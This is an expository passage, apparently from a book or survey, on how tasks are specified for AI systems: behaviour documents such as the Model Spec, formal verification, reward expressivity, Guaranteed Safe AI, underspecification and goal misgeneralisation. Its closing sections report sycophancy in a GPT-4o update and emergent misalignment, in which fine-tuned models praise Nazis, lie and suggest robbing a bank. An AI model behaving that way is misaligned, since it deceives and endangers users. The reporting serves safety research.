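Wagner and colleagues also use "formal" in a different sense from the one that applies to sorting. For them, a formal specification is the output itself, such as the pixels or the program code. The two sorting clauses are formal but don't spell out a program, and they are shorter than most programs that satisfy them. Specifying a translation formally in Wagner and colleagues' sense means writing the German oneself. A bilingual author who wants particular wording can sensibly do this, but a user who knows no German can't, however exact the requirements.

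### Requirements outside the request

Some requirements missing from a request are written down elsewhere. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, studied 1,899 tasks in which a model receives a long document, such as a manual or a set of regulations, and then a short request. In one example, the request is to find anomalies in a stream of events. According to the document, the log must contain an exact warning label whenever an event number is missing. A model that finds the missing number but omits the label fails the task.

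The benchmark grades these tasks with 31,592 checks. Zhong and colleagues classified 55.4% of them as testing a local rule about how to do the task, 22.6% as testing the content of the answer, and the rest as ambiguous. Of the checks on local rules, 95.5% could be traced to the supplied context, but only 23.3% could be inferred from the user's request. Only 70 of the roughly 17,500 had no basis in the context, and some excerpts were too short to judge. These figures probably make the rules look easier to find than they are, because a rule is easier to find when you already know which one to look for.

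GPT-5.1 passed 76% of the checks but only 22.6% of the tasks, because a task has about 17 checks on average and a model must pass them all. In three quarters of the tasks it failed by a single check, the missed check concerned a local rule.

The researchers then had the model list the requirements before answering, write a draft, check it against the list and repair it. The success rate rose to 28.1%. Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller open model improved by similar amounts. Giving the model a list made for a different task pushed the rate below the original level, so the content of the list mattered. The improvement resembles the result with self-written briefs, where models also did better after stating what the context implied. Most of the failures remained, even though the lists covered 94.4% of the graded rules.

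People leave even more for the surroundings to make clear when the task is physical. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (October 2026), Xu and Wu showed 50 people videos of 15 household tasks and asked each person to write the instructions they would give another human. The researchers broke every task into steps, each with an action, an object and a destination, and examined which of these the 750 instructions mentioned.

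Instructions grew from 9.1 words for one-step tasks to 15.8 words for tasks with three or more steps, but the share of required details that people mentioned in any form fell from 95% to 74%. The share they named directly, so that a listener wouldn't have to look around to identify anything, fell from 89% to 27%. People wrote things like "put all the yellow objects in the left bin" and left the listener to find the objects and plan the steps.

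Xu and Wu then gave different wordings of 120 simulated tasks to a robot control model called $\pi_{0.5}$. Each wording below still listed the steps separately.

| What the instruction contained | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Every action, object and destination by name | 38.0 |
| Objects or places described by how they appear in the scene | 35.2 |
| The desired result instead of the action | 33.5 |
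| Actions only, with objects and places omitted | 26.9 |
| Only the purpose, such as wanting things sorted | 22.8 |

The robot performed fairly well when it could see what the words left out, but much worse when it had to infer the goal from the purpose. Combining several steps into one phrase, which people do more often in longer tasks, lowered performance by a further 8 to 10 points. But the robot failed 62% of the time even with complete instructions, so better wording would solve only part of the problem. The participants were also writing for people, and might have been more explicit with a robot.

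### Documents that describe intended behaviour

Developers write down some of the requirements that users leave unsaid. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are long published documents, in ordinary English, about how a model should behave. The Model Spec has a rule that directly covers translation, under which an assistant asked to transform a text should change only what the user asked it to change. The February 2025 version also gives quoted text no authority to issue instructions, which is relevant when a user wants a question translated rather than answered.

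The philosopher Travis LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) that AI systems can't share human values reliably without language. LaCroix compares the developer and the AI system to a car owner and a mechanic. The owner delegates a job to someone who knows more and may want something else. LaCroix sees this mainly as a problem of missing information, and argues that in complex cases only language is rich enough to convey it, because a limited vocabulary can be combined into unlimited new sentences.

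One objection is that a dishonest mechanic will overcharge however clearly the owner describes the repair. LaCroix answers that an owner with all of the mechanic's information could write a contract that left no room for cheating. This solution requires the owner to have that information as well as describe the job well, and a behaviour document provides only the description. Translation is a partial counterexample to the need for description, because a parallel corpus conveys a complex task without describing it, although the corpus itself consists of language.

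A document can't train a network directly, so developers turn it into examples and scores. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer a request, criticise its answer against a written principle, and revise it. They fine-tuned the model on the revisions. The model then judged which of two answers better fitted a principle, and these judgements supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said it had used Claude to produce several kinds of training data from the document, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses.

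OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model receives a request and the relevant safety rules, and reasons about the rules before answering. A second model, which also has the rules, selects the best results. OpenAI then fine-tunes the first model on these results with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall and apply them. Further reinforcement learning rewards answers that the second model rates highly.

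Neither method guarantees that the finished model follows the document. According to *SpecEval* (2025), an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic (quicker to flatter and agree), contrary to the Model Spec. The paper describes an automatic test in which one model writes prompts for each statement in a developer's document, a second responds, and a third judges whether the response complies. Applied to 16 models from six developers, the test found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Its main scores use the developer's own model as both the subject and the judge. A high score is therefore weaker evidence than a low one, because a model that misreads a rule may misread it in both roles.

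In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues looked for weak points in the documents by writing scenarios that set two reasonable principles against each other and comparing the responses of twelve leading models. The responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Divergence can indicate that a document is vague or contradictory, but it can also come from differences in training. Comparing responses also would not reveal a contradiction that every model resolves in the same way.

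Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, therefore examined the text without testing any model's behaviour. They divided the Model Spec of 18 August 2026 into 405 rules. Each rule has a precondition $P$, which states when it applies, and a postcondition $Q$, which states what the assistant must then do. OpenAI also ranks its rules by authority, so a higher rule overrides a lower one. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if there is a situation $s$ such that

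$$P_1(s) \;\wedge\; P_2(s) \;\wedge\; \text{no behaviour satisfies both } Q_1(s) \text{ and } Q_2(s),$$

once the document's examples and exceptions have been taken into account.

$P$ and $Q$ stay in English despite the test's formal appearance, and a language model judges whether the condition holds. Xie and colleagues chose not to translate the rules into logic because translation tends to erase the differences between "may", "should" and "must", and between a default and a strict requirement. When they simply asked the model to find conflicts, it reported 221, of which human reviewers confirmed three. An exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved most of the others. When they required a concrete situation and an argument that nothing in the context resolved the conflict, the model reported 13, of which the reviewers confirmed five.

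One of the five is a request to translate "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". The developer wants only the translation, which another program will read. The assistant has one rule to carry out such a task without comment and another to point out false premises. A professional translator might not see a conflict, since the mistake is in the source text and the client hasn't asked for a fact check. Whether the second rule applies depends on what counts as a premise of the request, which the Model Spec doesn't specify.

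Another confirmed case doesn't fit the definition. A parent who has described putting a child at risk asks the assistant for reassurance. One rule allows the assistant to be polite to avoid worsening certain concerns, and another forbids flattery. But an assistant doesn't violate a permission by not using it, so withholding the reassurance would satisfy both rules. Still, the reviewers found an uncertainty about what OpenAI wants. OpenAI's developers responded positively to all five reports and have begun internal discussions.

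### Between formal and implicit

Behaviour documents are explicit and structured but not formal, like the specifications that translators and clients agree in advance. No program can check an answer against the Model Spec without an interpretation of its rules. People and models interpret the rules differently, as the disputed conflicts show. Where a document doesn't cover a situation, the model's behaviour depends on its other training.

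These documents are closer to implicit specification than they appear, because the network learns from conversations, revisions and scores that a model produced when given the rules. If that model misinterprets a rule or rarely produces examples of it, the training data will convey a different rule from the written one. A brief in a prompt is more direct because the model processes the words while doing the task, but it still relies on training to interpret them.

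Writing the rules down still has a large advantage over leaving them in a corpus. An ordinary parallel corpus has no list of intentions that someone could read to find a default of "he" for doctors in translations from Turkish. Outsiders found conflicting instructions in the Model Spec for about $56 in computing costs, and OpenAI can correct a sentence once it knows about the problem. However, the correction doesn't change a model already trained on the old sentence, and OpenAI doesn't disclose which version of the document each model learned from.

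## Formal specifications for other learned systems

Some learned systems have specifications that a program can check, unlike the Model Spec, which nobody can apply without interpreting it. Most of these specifications state one property, such as giving steady answers or keeping a safe distance, and leave the rest of the task to data or people.

### Robustness takes the right answer for granted

An image classifier can change its answer when somebody alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers therefore check for local robustness. A network $f$ is locally robust at an input $x$, for a chosen distance $\delta$, if

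$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

The expression $\|x - x'\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number in the input. For a photograph, this means no pixel value changes by more than $\delta$.

The formula requires every nearby input to get the same label, but that label can be wrong. If a network labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and does the same for every nearby picture, it is locally robust at that input. A person still has to supply the correct label for $x$. Someone also has to choose $\delta$, because a large enough change would turn the picture into something else.

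Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, classify the properties that researchers check. These are some of their categories:

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Small changes to the input leave the output alone | Slight noise in a photograph |
| Semantic invariance | Changes that don't matter to the task leave the output alone | A detector still finds a car after it moves across the picture |
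| Monotonicity | A better input never gets a worse output | A higher income never turns an approved loan into a refusal |
| Fairness | Sensitive attributes don't affect the output | Men and women have the same chance of a loan |
| Input–output relation | If the input meets condition $P$, the output meets condition $Q$ | A sorting network returns a sorted list |

A network that refused every loan would be robust, monotone and fair in this sense, because these properties, like the consistency tests for translation software, only compare a system's outputs with each other. An input–output relation can specify which outputs are right, but only if someone can write down $Q$.

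### A network that steers aircraft

Engineers could write such conditions for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and recommends a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict". An early version looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was hard to accommodate on certified aircraft hardware. Developers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes.

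Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks accept continuous inputs, so a fault could lie between any two test cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) instead used an algorithm that searches a whole region of inputs for a violation of the required property. If it proves there is none, the property holds.

The difficulty comes from the networks' 300 ReLU units, each of which outputs $\max(0, z)$ for an input $z$. Fixing which units output zero leaves a set of linear equations that standard methods solve easily, but 300 units allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex avoids most of them by temporarily allowing units' outputs to differ from $\max(0, z)$ while it looks for a solution. It then corrects those units one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only for a unit that keeps needing correction.

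Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Situation | Required advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Failed on 35 of 36 networks |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Held on all 42 networks tested |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Held on the one network tested |
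| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer in the time allowed |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Failed on the one network tested |

For the last property, the algorithm found an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown a similar discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For the first failed property, the networks could keep recommending a turn even when the other aircraft was far away, because they tend to repeat their previous advice. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable. They could set the formula aside and keep the networks only because they had an idea of good advice that the formula did not contain.

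None of the ten properties states that the aircraft won't collide. Such a property would require a model of how both aircraft move after the advice, which Katz and colleagues leave to future work. Their program used rounded arithmetic for speed. They monitored the rounding errors but concede that this is not a strict guarantee. Later work such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

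### Rewards as statements of a task

The advice in the ACAS Xu table came from a calculation that weighed the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. Reinforcement learning also starts from numbers of this kind. A reward function $r(s, a)$ gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the agent's task is to make the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Bigr]$$

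as large as possible, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This is a complete formal statement of a task, even if a trained agent may not end up pursuing it.

Some tasks can't be specified to a learning agent with a reward function that depends only on the current state and action, however clearly the person writing it understands what they want. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. One such task is to walk across a grid always in the same direction, where any of the four directions will do.

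Another of their examples shows why. In a simple version, an agent moves back and forth between rooms A and B whatever it does, and each room has a red and a blue button. The task is to use a different button in each room. Let $a_R$ and $a_B$ be the total rewards for always pressing red or blue in room A, and $b_R$ and $b_B$ the same for room B. The two acceptable policies earn $a_R + b_B$ and $a_B + b_R$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $a_R + b_R$ and $a_B + b_B$. But

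$$(a_R + b_B) + (a_B + b_R) = (a_R + b_R) + (a_B + b_B),$$

so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. If red–blue and blue–red each earn 10, then red–red and blue–blue earn 20 between them. Either both of them also earn 10, or one earns more.

The same arithmetic applies to translation. A translator working into German may render "Saturday" as either "Samstag" or "Sonnabend", but should normally use the same word throughout. If a reward scores each sentence of a two-sentence document separately, the two consistent versions together have the same total score as the two mixed ones. No such reward can express the requirement for consistency, so training a system on it does not encourage consistent terms.

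The usual remedy is to add information to the state. If the state records which button the agent last pressed, a reward can be given for pressing the other one. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because these become harder to learn from as the history grows. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment, or reports that none exists. When they ran it on randomly chosen tasks in environments with only a few states and actions, some tasks could not be expressed under nearly every setting they tried. The problem therefore extends beyond contrived puzzles, but the result concerns one way of specifying tasks, and other formal languages may do better.

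*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which Markovian rewards can express three further kinds of task: balancing several objectives, avoiding risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. "Always keep a way back to the charging station open" is a modal task because it requires the agent to be able to return, whether or not it ever does.

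Designers can also state a task as an equation between networks. *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks* (Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) writes the task of an encoder and a decoder as $\text{dec}(\text{enc}(x)) = x$, meaning that the decoder recovers whatever the encoder received. Training translation systems without sentence pairs relied on a similar equation, which required that translating a sentence into another language and back recover the original. A consistently wrong translator could also satisfy that equation. Fan and colleagues do not expect anyone to find a general method for turning descriptions in ordinary language into such equations. If one existed, they write, deep learning would amount to choosing settings.

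### Conditions on a whole sequence

Temporal logic avoids the problem with the buttons because its formulas describe a whole sequence of events. The operator $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment from now on" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment from now on". The grid task that no reward could express then takes one line:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\text{up} \;\vee\; \mathbf{G}\,\text{down} \;\vee\; \mathbf{G}\,\text{left} \;\vee\; \mathbf{G}\,\text{right}$$

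Seshia and colleagues give a formula for a car's emergency brakes:

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\text{moving} \Rightarrow \text{dist}(x_{\text{car}}, x_{\text{object}}) > \Delta]$$

Whenever the car is moving, it must be more than $\Delta$ from the nearest object. With $\Delta$ set to 2 metres, a program can check a recorded drive moment by moment:

| Second | Moving | Distance (m) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
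| 0 | Yes | 9.0 | Holds |
| 1 | Yes | 5.0 | Holds |
| 2 | No | 2.2 | Holds |
| 3 | No | 1.5 | Holds, because the car has stopped |
| 4 | Yes | 1.6 | Violated |

Between seconds 2 and 3, a pedestrian steps towards the stationary car. This breaks no rule. At second 4, the car backs away from the pedestrian. Most people would consider this sensible, but it violates the formula, which requires the car to stay where it is until the pedestrian leaves. A car that never leaves the garage satisfies the formula, so a full specification would need another clause, such as $\mathbf{F}\,\text{arrived}$. A designer can find and repair such faults by working through cases, because the rule is short enough to read.

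The formula also depends on the true distance to a pedestrian, but it doesn't define what a pedestrian looks like. A neural network in the car has to recognise pedestrians from camera images, and Seshia and colleagues think a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception is very hard, if not impossible, to write. They recommend specifying the whole vehicle instead. This works because the vehicle's purpose involves positions and speeds, which are easy to express mathematically. A translator isn't part of a larger system with a simpler purpose, unless the reader's response is counted as part of that system.

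To test the whole vehicle, engineers still need cases in which they know where the pedestrians are. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues propose using simulators, which generate each picture from a description of the scene. If the description includes a pedestrian, the network should find one, and a program can check this without a person looking at the picture. But the simulator's builders decide what pedestrians look like, so a network could pass every test and still miss a pedestrian unlike those in the simulator, such as someone carrying a large umbrella.

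### Learning the rule from examples

People who can't write a formula can often show what they want. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for inferring an explicit rule from one or two demonstrations.

Their example takes place on a grid of 64 tiles, some of which are lava, water, drying tiles or recharging points. An agent heads for a recharging point, but a gust of wind pushes it into water. It then detours to a drying tile before recharging. The detour makes sense if a wet agent has to dry off before it recharges, but would be strange if the task were only to avoid lava and recharge.

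The method turns this reasoning into a search over finite automata, which are machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read a sequence of events. The correct automaton has to track whether the agent is wet. A recharging point leads to success if the agent is dry and to failure if it is wet, and a drying tile makes the agent dry again.

The program proposes an automaton and calculates how an agent with that task would probably behave. It then finds where the demonstration departs most from this prediction and imagines another route the agent could have taken there, such as going straight to recharge while wet. It labels that route a failure and looks for a small automaton that agrees with the new label. Each candidate $\varphi$ gets the score

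$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\, h(\varphi),$$

where $h$ is the surprisal of the demonstrations if $\varphi$ were the task, $\theta$ sets how much that counts, and lower is better. The size term stops the program from choosing an elaborate rule that fits one demonstration exactly.

When the researchers gave the program the rules about lava and recharging, it found a good candidate from a single unfinished demonstration in fewer than six rounds. With two complete demonstrations and no rules, it learned that lava means failure and that a wet agent must dry off before recharging. The learned automata still differed from the true one, mainly where the demonstrations could not distinguish them. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit. If there is no lava where someone demonstrates the task, nobody can learn from the demonstration that the agent should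 avoid lava.

Learning an automaton turns implicit evidence into a specification that a person can read and a program can check, which a parallel corpus alone never provides. A designer who sees the automaton may notice the missing rule about lava and add it. But the researchers had reduced the world to a few colours of tile before the search began. To learn a translation rule this way, the program would need basic terms like "keeps the meaning" or "sounds natural", which nobody has managed to define.

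### Guaranteed Safe AI

The methods so far check a network's outputs or one machine in a limited setting. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to very capable AI systems. In this plan, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not.

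For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate genetic sequences to disease, the specification would exclude sequences that could help produce a pathogen, and the verifier would put an upper bound on the probability that the machine fills a dangerous order. Local robustness needs no world model because it concerns only a system's inputs and outputs, whereas harm depends on what happens after the output is produced.

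The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for a plan of $n$ steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this gives a chance of about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. An aircraft regulator would not accept the second figure, although it is a minimum and the real chance may be much better.

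One example is translation between programming languages, such as from C to Rust. Unlike a French sentence, a program has a mathematically defined effect, so the specification can require the Rust program to do the same as the C program on every permitted input. It also requires the Rust program to be free of certain security flaws. The two requirements can conflict, since a faithful copy of a flawed program has the same flaw, and somebody has to decide which inputs the equivalence should cover. Even so, most of this task can be formally specified, like sorting and unlike translation between human languages.

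An obvious criticism is that writing the specification is the hard part, and Dalrymple and colleagues make much of this criticism themselves. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person and the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. Forbidding only advice the chatbot believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A substitute that is easier to measure could fail under optimisation, as translation metrics did.

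Their list of applications supports the criticism. The specification for a medical assistant is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the one for a household robot includes ensuring that no harm comes to people. No verifier could check these plain-English aims. The paper's scale for specifications runs from 0 (none) to 7 (everything people might want, in every context). The Model Spec would be at level 2, which covers natural-language documents that an AI system interprets.

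Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. Designers can start with limited properties that are already easy to state, such as a computer that provably rejects logins without the right credentials. They can require more than safety needs, for instance by forbidding a system from influencing anything outside a narrow channel. As AI systems improve, they can also help to write specifications, criticise them and find cases where two proposed specifications differ. These replies are strong for narrow applications but weaker for a general assistant, because a rule that forbids most influence on the world would also rule out most of the help people want from the assistant.

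Another reply is that almost every approach to AI safety needs a formal specification, or at least a formal training objective. But a training objective can be useful without defining the task. Translation developers can work with such an objective because people later read the output and complain about it. If a specification is wrong, a proof that the system meets it won't reveal the mistake in the way those complaints do.

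The paper also argues that a system can solve complex problems reliably in an open-ended domain only if someone gives it a formalisation of what solving them means. It limits this claim to domains where new cases do not resemble the training cases in the way that statistical learning assumes. The claim mostly does not apply to ordinary translation, because next week's news is written in much the same language as last week's. This position is closer to Drexler's than it appears, and Dalrymple credits Drexler with an earlier design that separated specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

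In 2026 the general version of the plan is still a research programme. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that formal methods can analyse. It cites progress on separate pieces, such as models whose error researchers can measure, but presents their combination as a vision. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, surveys 163 works and warns that accurate prediction does not make a world model safe, since errors can also enter through memory, planning or later updates. Yu also identifies measurements still needed to connect a model's behaviour with safety in actual use.

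### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Specification, system and verifier are already used together in software. A language model can write a program along with a proof that it meets a specification, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. Users then have to trust the specification and the checker, but not the model.

Suppose that the task is to return the largest number in a list $l$, and the specification for a program $f$ is

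$$f(l) \ge x \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } l.$$

A program that adds 1 to the largest number in the list satisfies this formula, and the proof is short and valid. For the list 3, 8, 5, the program returns 9. The formula omits the requirement that $f(l)$ be in the list. No proof checker could have detected the omission, because its only information about the task is the formula.

Benchmarks from 2025 measured how often models make such mistakes. Zhe Ye and colleagues built Verina, in which a model receives 189 programming tasks in ordinary language and has to write code, a specification and a proof for each. The best model in their first tests wrote correct code for about 61% of the tasks, but only about half of its specifications allowed exactly the right outputs, and it completed fewer than 4% of the proofs. Another benchmark, CLEVER, requires the model to prove that its specification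 is equivalent to a hidden one written by people. Both benchmarks judge a model's specification by comparing it with a human one.

Later that year, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested models on thousands of problems that already had formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, and on 27% in Lean, a more general language for proofs. Adding a description of each task in ordinary language made no significant difference. This is unsurprising, because success meant satisfying the formal clauses, and a description of the programmer's intent could help only with finding a proof. The group also reported that results on an older Dafny benchmark had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. At that rate, proofs will soon be easy to produce, and more of the remaining errors will be in specifications that people accepted without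 reading carefully.

### Pointing to someone who would know

When nobody can state a condition directly, a definition can refer to someone's judgement instead. The theory of whale translation did this with its bilingual mermaid, whose translations are correct by definition. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that a specification might define harm by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome.

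In 2012, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to make such a reference mathematically exact. His proposal starts with detailed recordings of a particular person's brain and uses a mathematical preference for simple programs to pick out one that reproduces the recorded behaviour. The definition places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with a practically unlimited computer and as much time as they want to think. Whatever goal the person finally writes down is the AI system's goal. Nobody would run this process, so the system would have to reason about its probable result, much as a mathematician can estimate a number without calculating every digit.

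This proposal shows that a definition can be formal without describing what people value, though Christiano did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Its weakness is how it identifies the person. If a different program is just as simple and reproduces the same recordings, but thinks differently afterwards, the definition is still exact but refers to the wrong mind. People would have to judge whether it had found the right mind, and they could not check by looking at the result.

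Translation has an obvious equivalent. For a source text $s$, the correct translations could be

$$T(s) = \{\, y : \text{an ideal translator could have written } y \text{ for } s \,\}.$$

This is less formal than it looks, because the condition inside the braces is in English, like the conditions in the Model Spec's test for conflicting rules. A program cannot check it, and people would disagree about who counts as ideal. A legal translator and a literary translator would handle the ambiguity in the French will differently, and each would be right for a particular reader.

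Definitions by reference can work well when the thing they refer to is available. For seventy years the metre was the length of a particular metal bar kept near Paris, and anyone with permission could compare another bar with it. The ideal translator is not available in this way, because nobody can give it a sentence to translate. Christiano's method could in principle replace the phrase "the ideal translator" with a definite mathematical object, by recording a real translator's brain and simulating it with unlimited time for each sentence. $T(s)$ would then be formal in that it had one exact answer, but not in the sense that applies to sorting, because no one could compute the answer and compare a translation with it.

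Parallel corpora and human ratings give developers evidence about the ideal translator. This evidence matters because the task is defined as producing what an ideal translator would write. A careless translation in the corpus is a mistake because an ideal translator would not have written it.

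## Behaviour that training leaves undetermined

A corpus and a set of human ratings are always finite, and several different behaviours can fit all of that evidence equally well. Epidemic forecasting has a version of this problem that is small enough to work through by hand. In a simple model, an infected person passes on the disease at a rate of $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of about

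$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

The early growth rate is 0.3 both when $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 1.3$ and $D = 1$, so early case counts can't distinguish the two cases. But at the peak of the epidemic, 40% of the population is infected in the first case and only 3% in the second. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) fitted this model to simulated data and found that the starting guess for $D$ determined the forecast.

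A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many systems that do equally well on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data.

### Fifty runs of one procedure

A neural network starts with random parameters and usually receives its examples in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and developers rarely care which seed they use. D'Amour and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed each time.

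On the standard test the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that the standard test doesn't cover. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pixelation was hard for all the networks, but the wider spread shows that they had learned different ways of recognising objects, which the standard test did not reveal. A network's standard score also barely predicted its score on the altered photographs, so choosing the one of the fifty with the highest standard score would not have helped.

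Language networks vary in the same way. The group trained BERT, a language model from Google, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But on test sentences about people in various professions, the correlation between a network's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A translation system's default pronoun for a doctor might therefore depend partly on the random seed when its training corpus is nearly balanced.

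Other failures appear in every run because the training data contains a misleading pattern. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training pictures, so any network that fitted those pictures well would use them. The untranslated German sentences in Khayrallah and Koehn's corpus were a fault of this kind. Retraining with new seeds can reveal underspecification, but it won't reveal these patterns, because every run learns them.

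### The coin at the end of the level

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can acquire an unintended goal in this way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only way to score is to reach the coin, which is worth 10 points. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

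The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward on every training level, and running to the right was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so without a baseline its success rate could be mistaken for partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

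Langosco and colleagues also varied the training levels. When they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test levels, and randomizing more levels increased this further. The reward stayed the same throughout. The randomized levels made a difference because running right no longer always earned the reward.

In another game, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. It kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region of the maze.

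"Run to the right" is only one description of what the CoinRun agent learned, since "go to the wall" also fits the training levels. To separate the two, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through, and it went through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that such an agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. This may explain why methods that used the internal state to decide when to ask for help asked only after the agent had made mistakes.

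### A right reward and a wrong goal

The boat that circled in the harbour scored well because its designer's formula was wrong. The CoinRun agent's reward matched exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent scored badly on it in new levels. Langosco and colleagues call the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. An agent that simply got stuck would have failed in a different and usually less dangerous way.

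*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. The researchers prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of unknown letters and then works out a sum. Every sample had exactly two unknowns, so "ask for what you don't know" and "always ask something first" fitted the samples equally well. When asked to evaluate "6 + 2", the model replied "What's 6?", even though the prompt also told it to give the answer once all the values were known. When Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system, they mean only that its behaviour looks like competent pursuit of that goal, whether or not it has a desire or an internal statement of the goal.

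Whether the specification was correct in these cases depends on what counts as part of it. The CoinRun reward was correct as a formula. But a learned system's design specification also includes its data, and the training levels always placed the coin at the end. With the data counted, the specification was incomplete, and adding varied levels made it somewhat more complete. Distinguishing the reward from the data is still useful in practice. A developer who sees the agent run past the coin should change the levels, since rewriting the reward would not help.

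### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. Nobody had asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fine-tuned model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This is known as emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, the researchers did not find it when the training requests asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so the code alone was not responsible.

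Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found it with other kinds of data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Each set produced broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested "Rob a bank".

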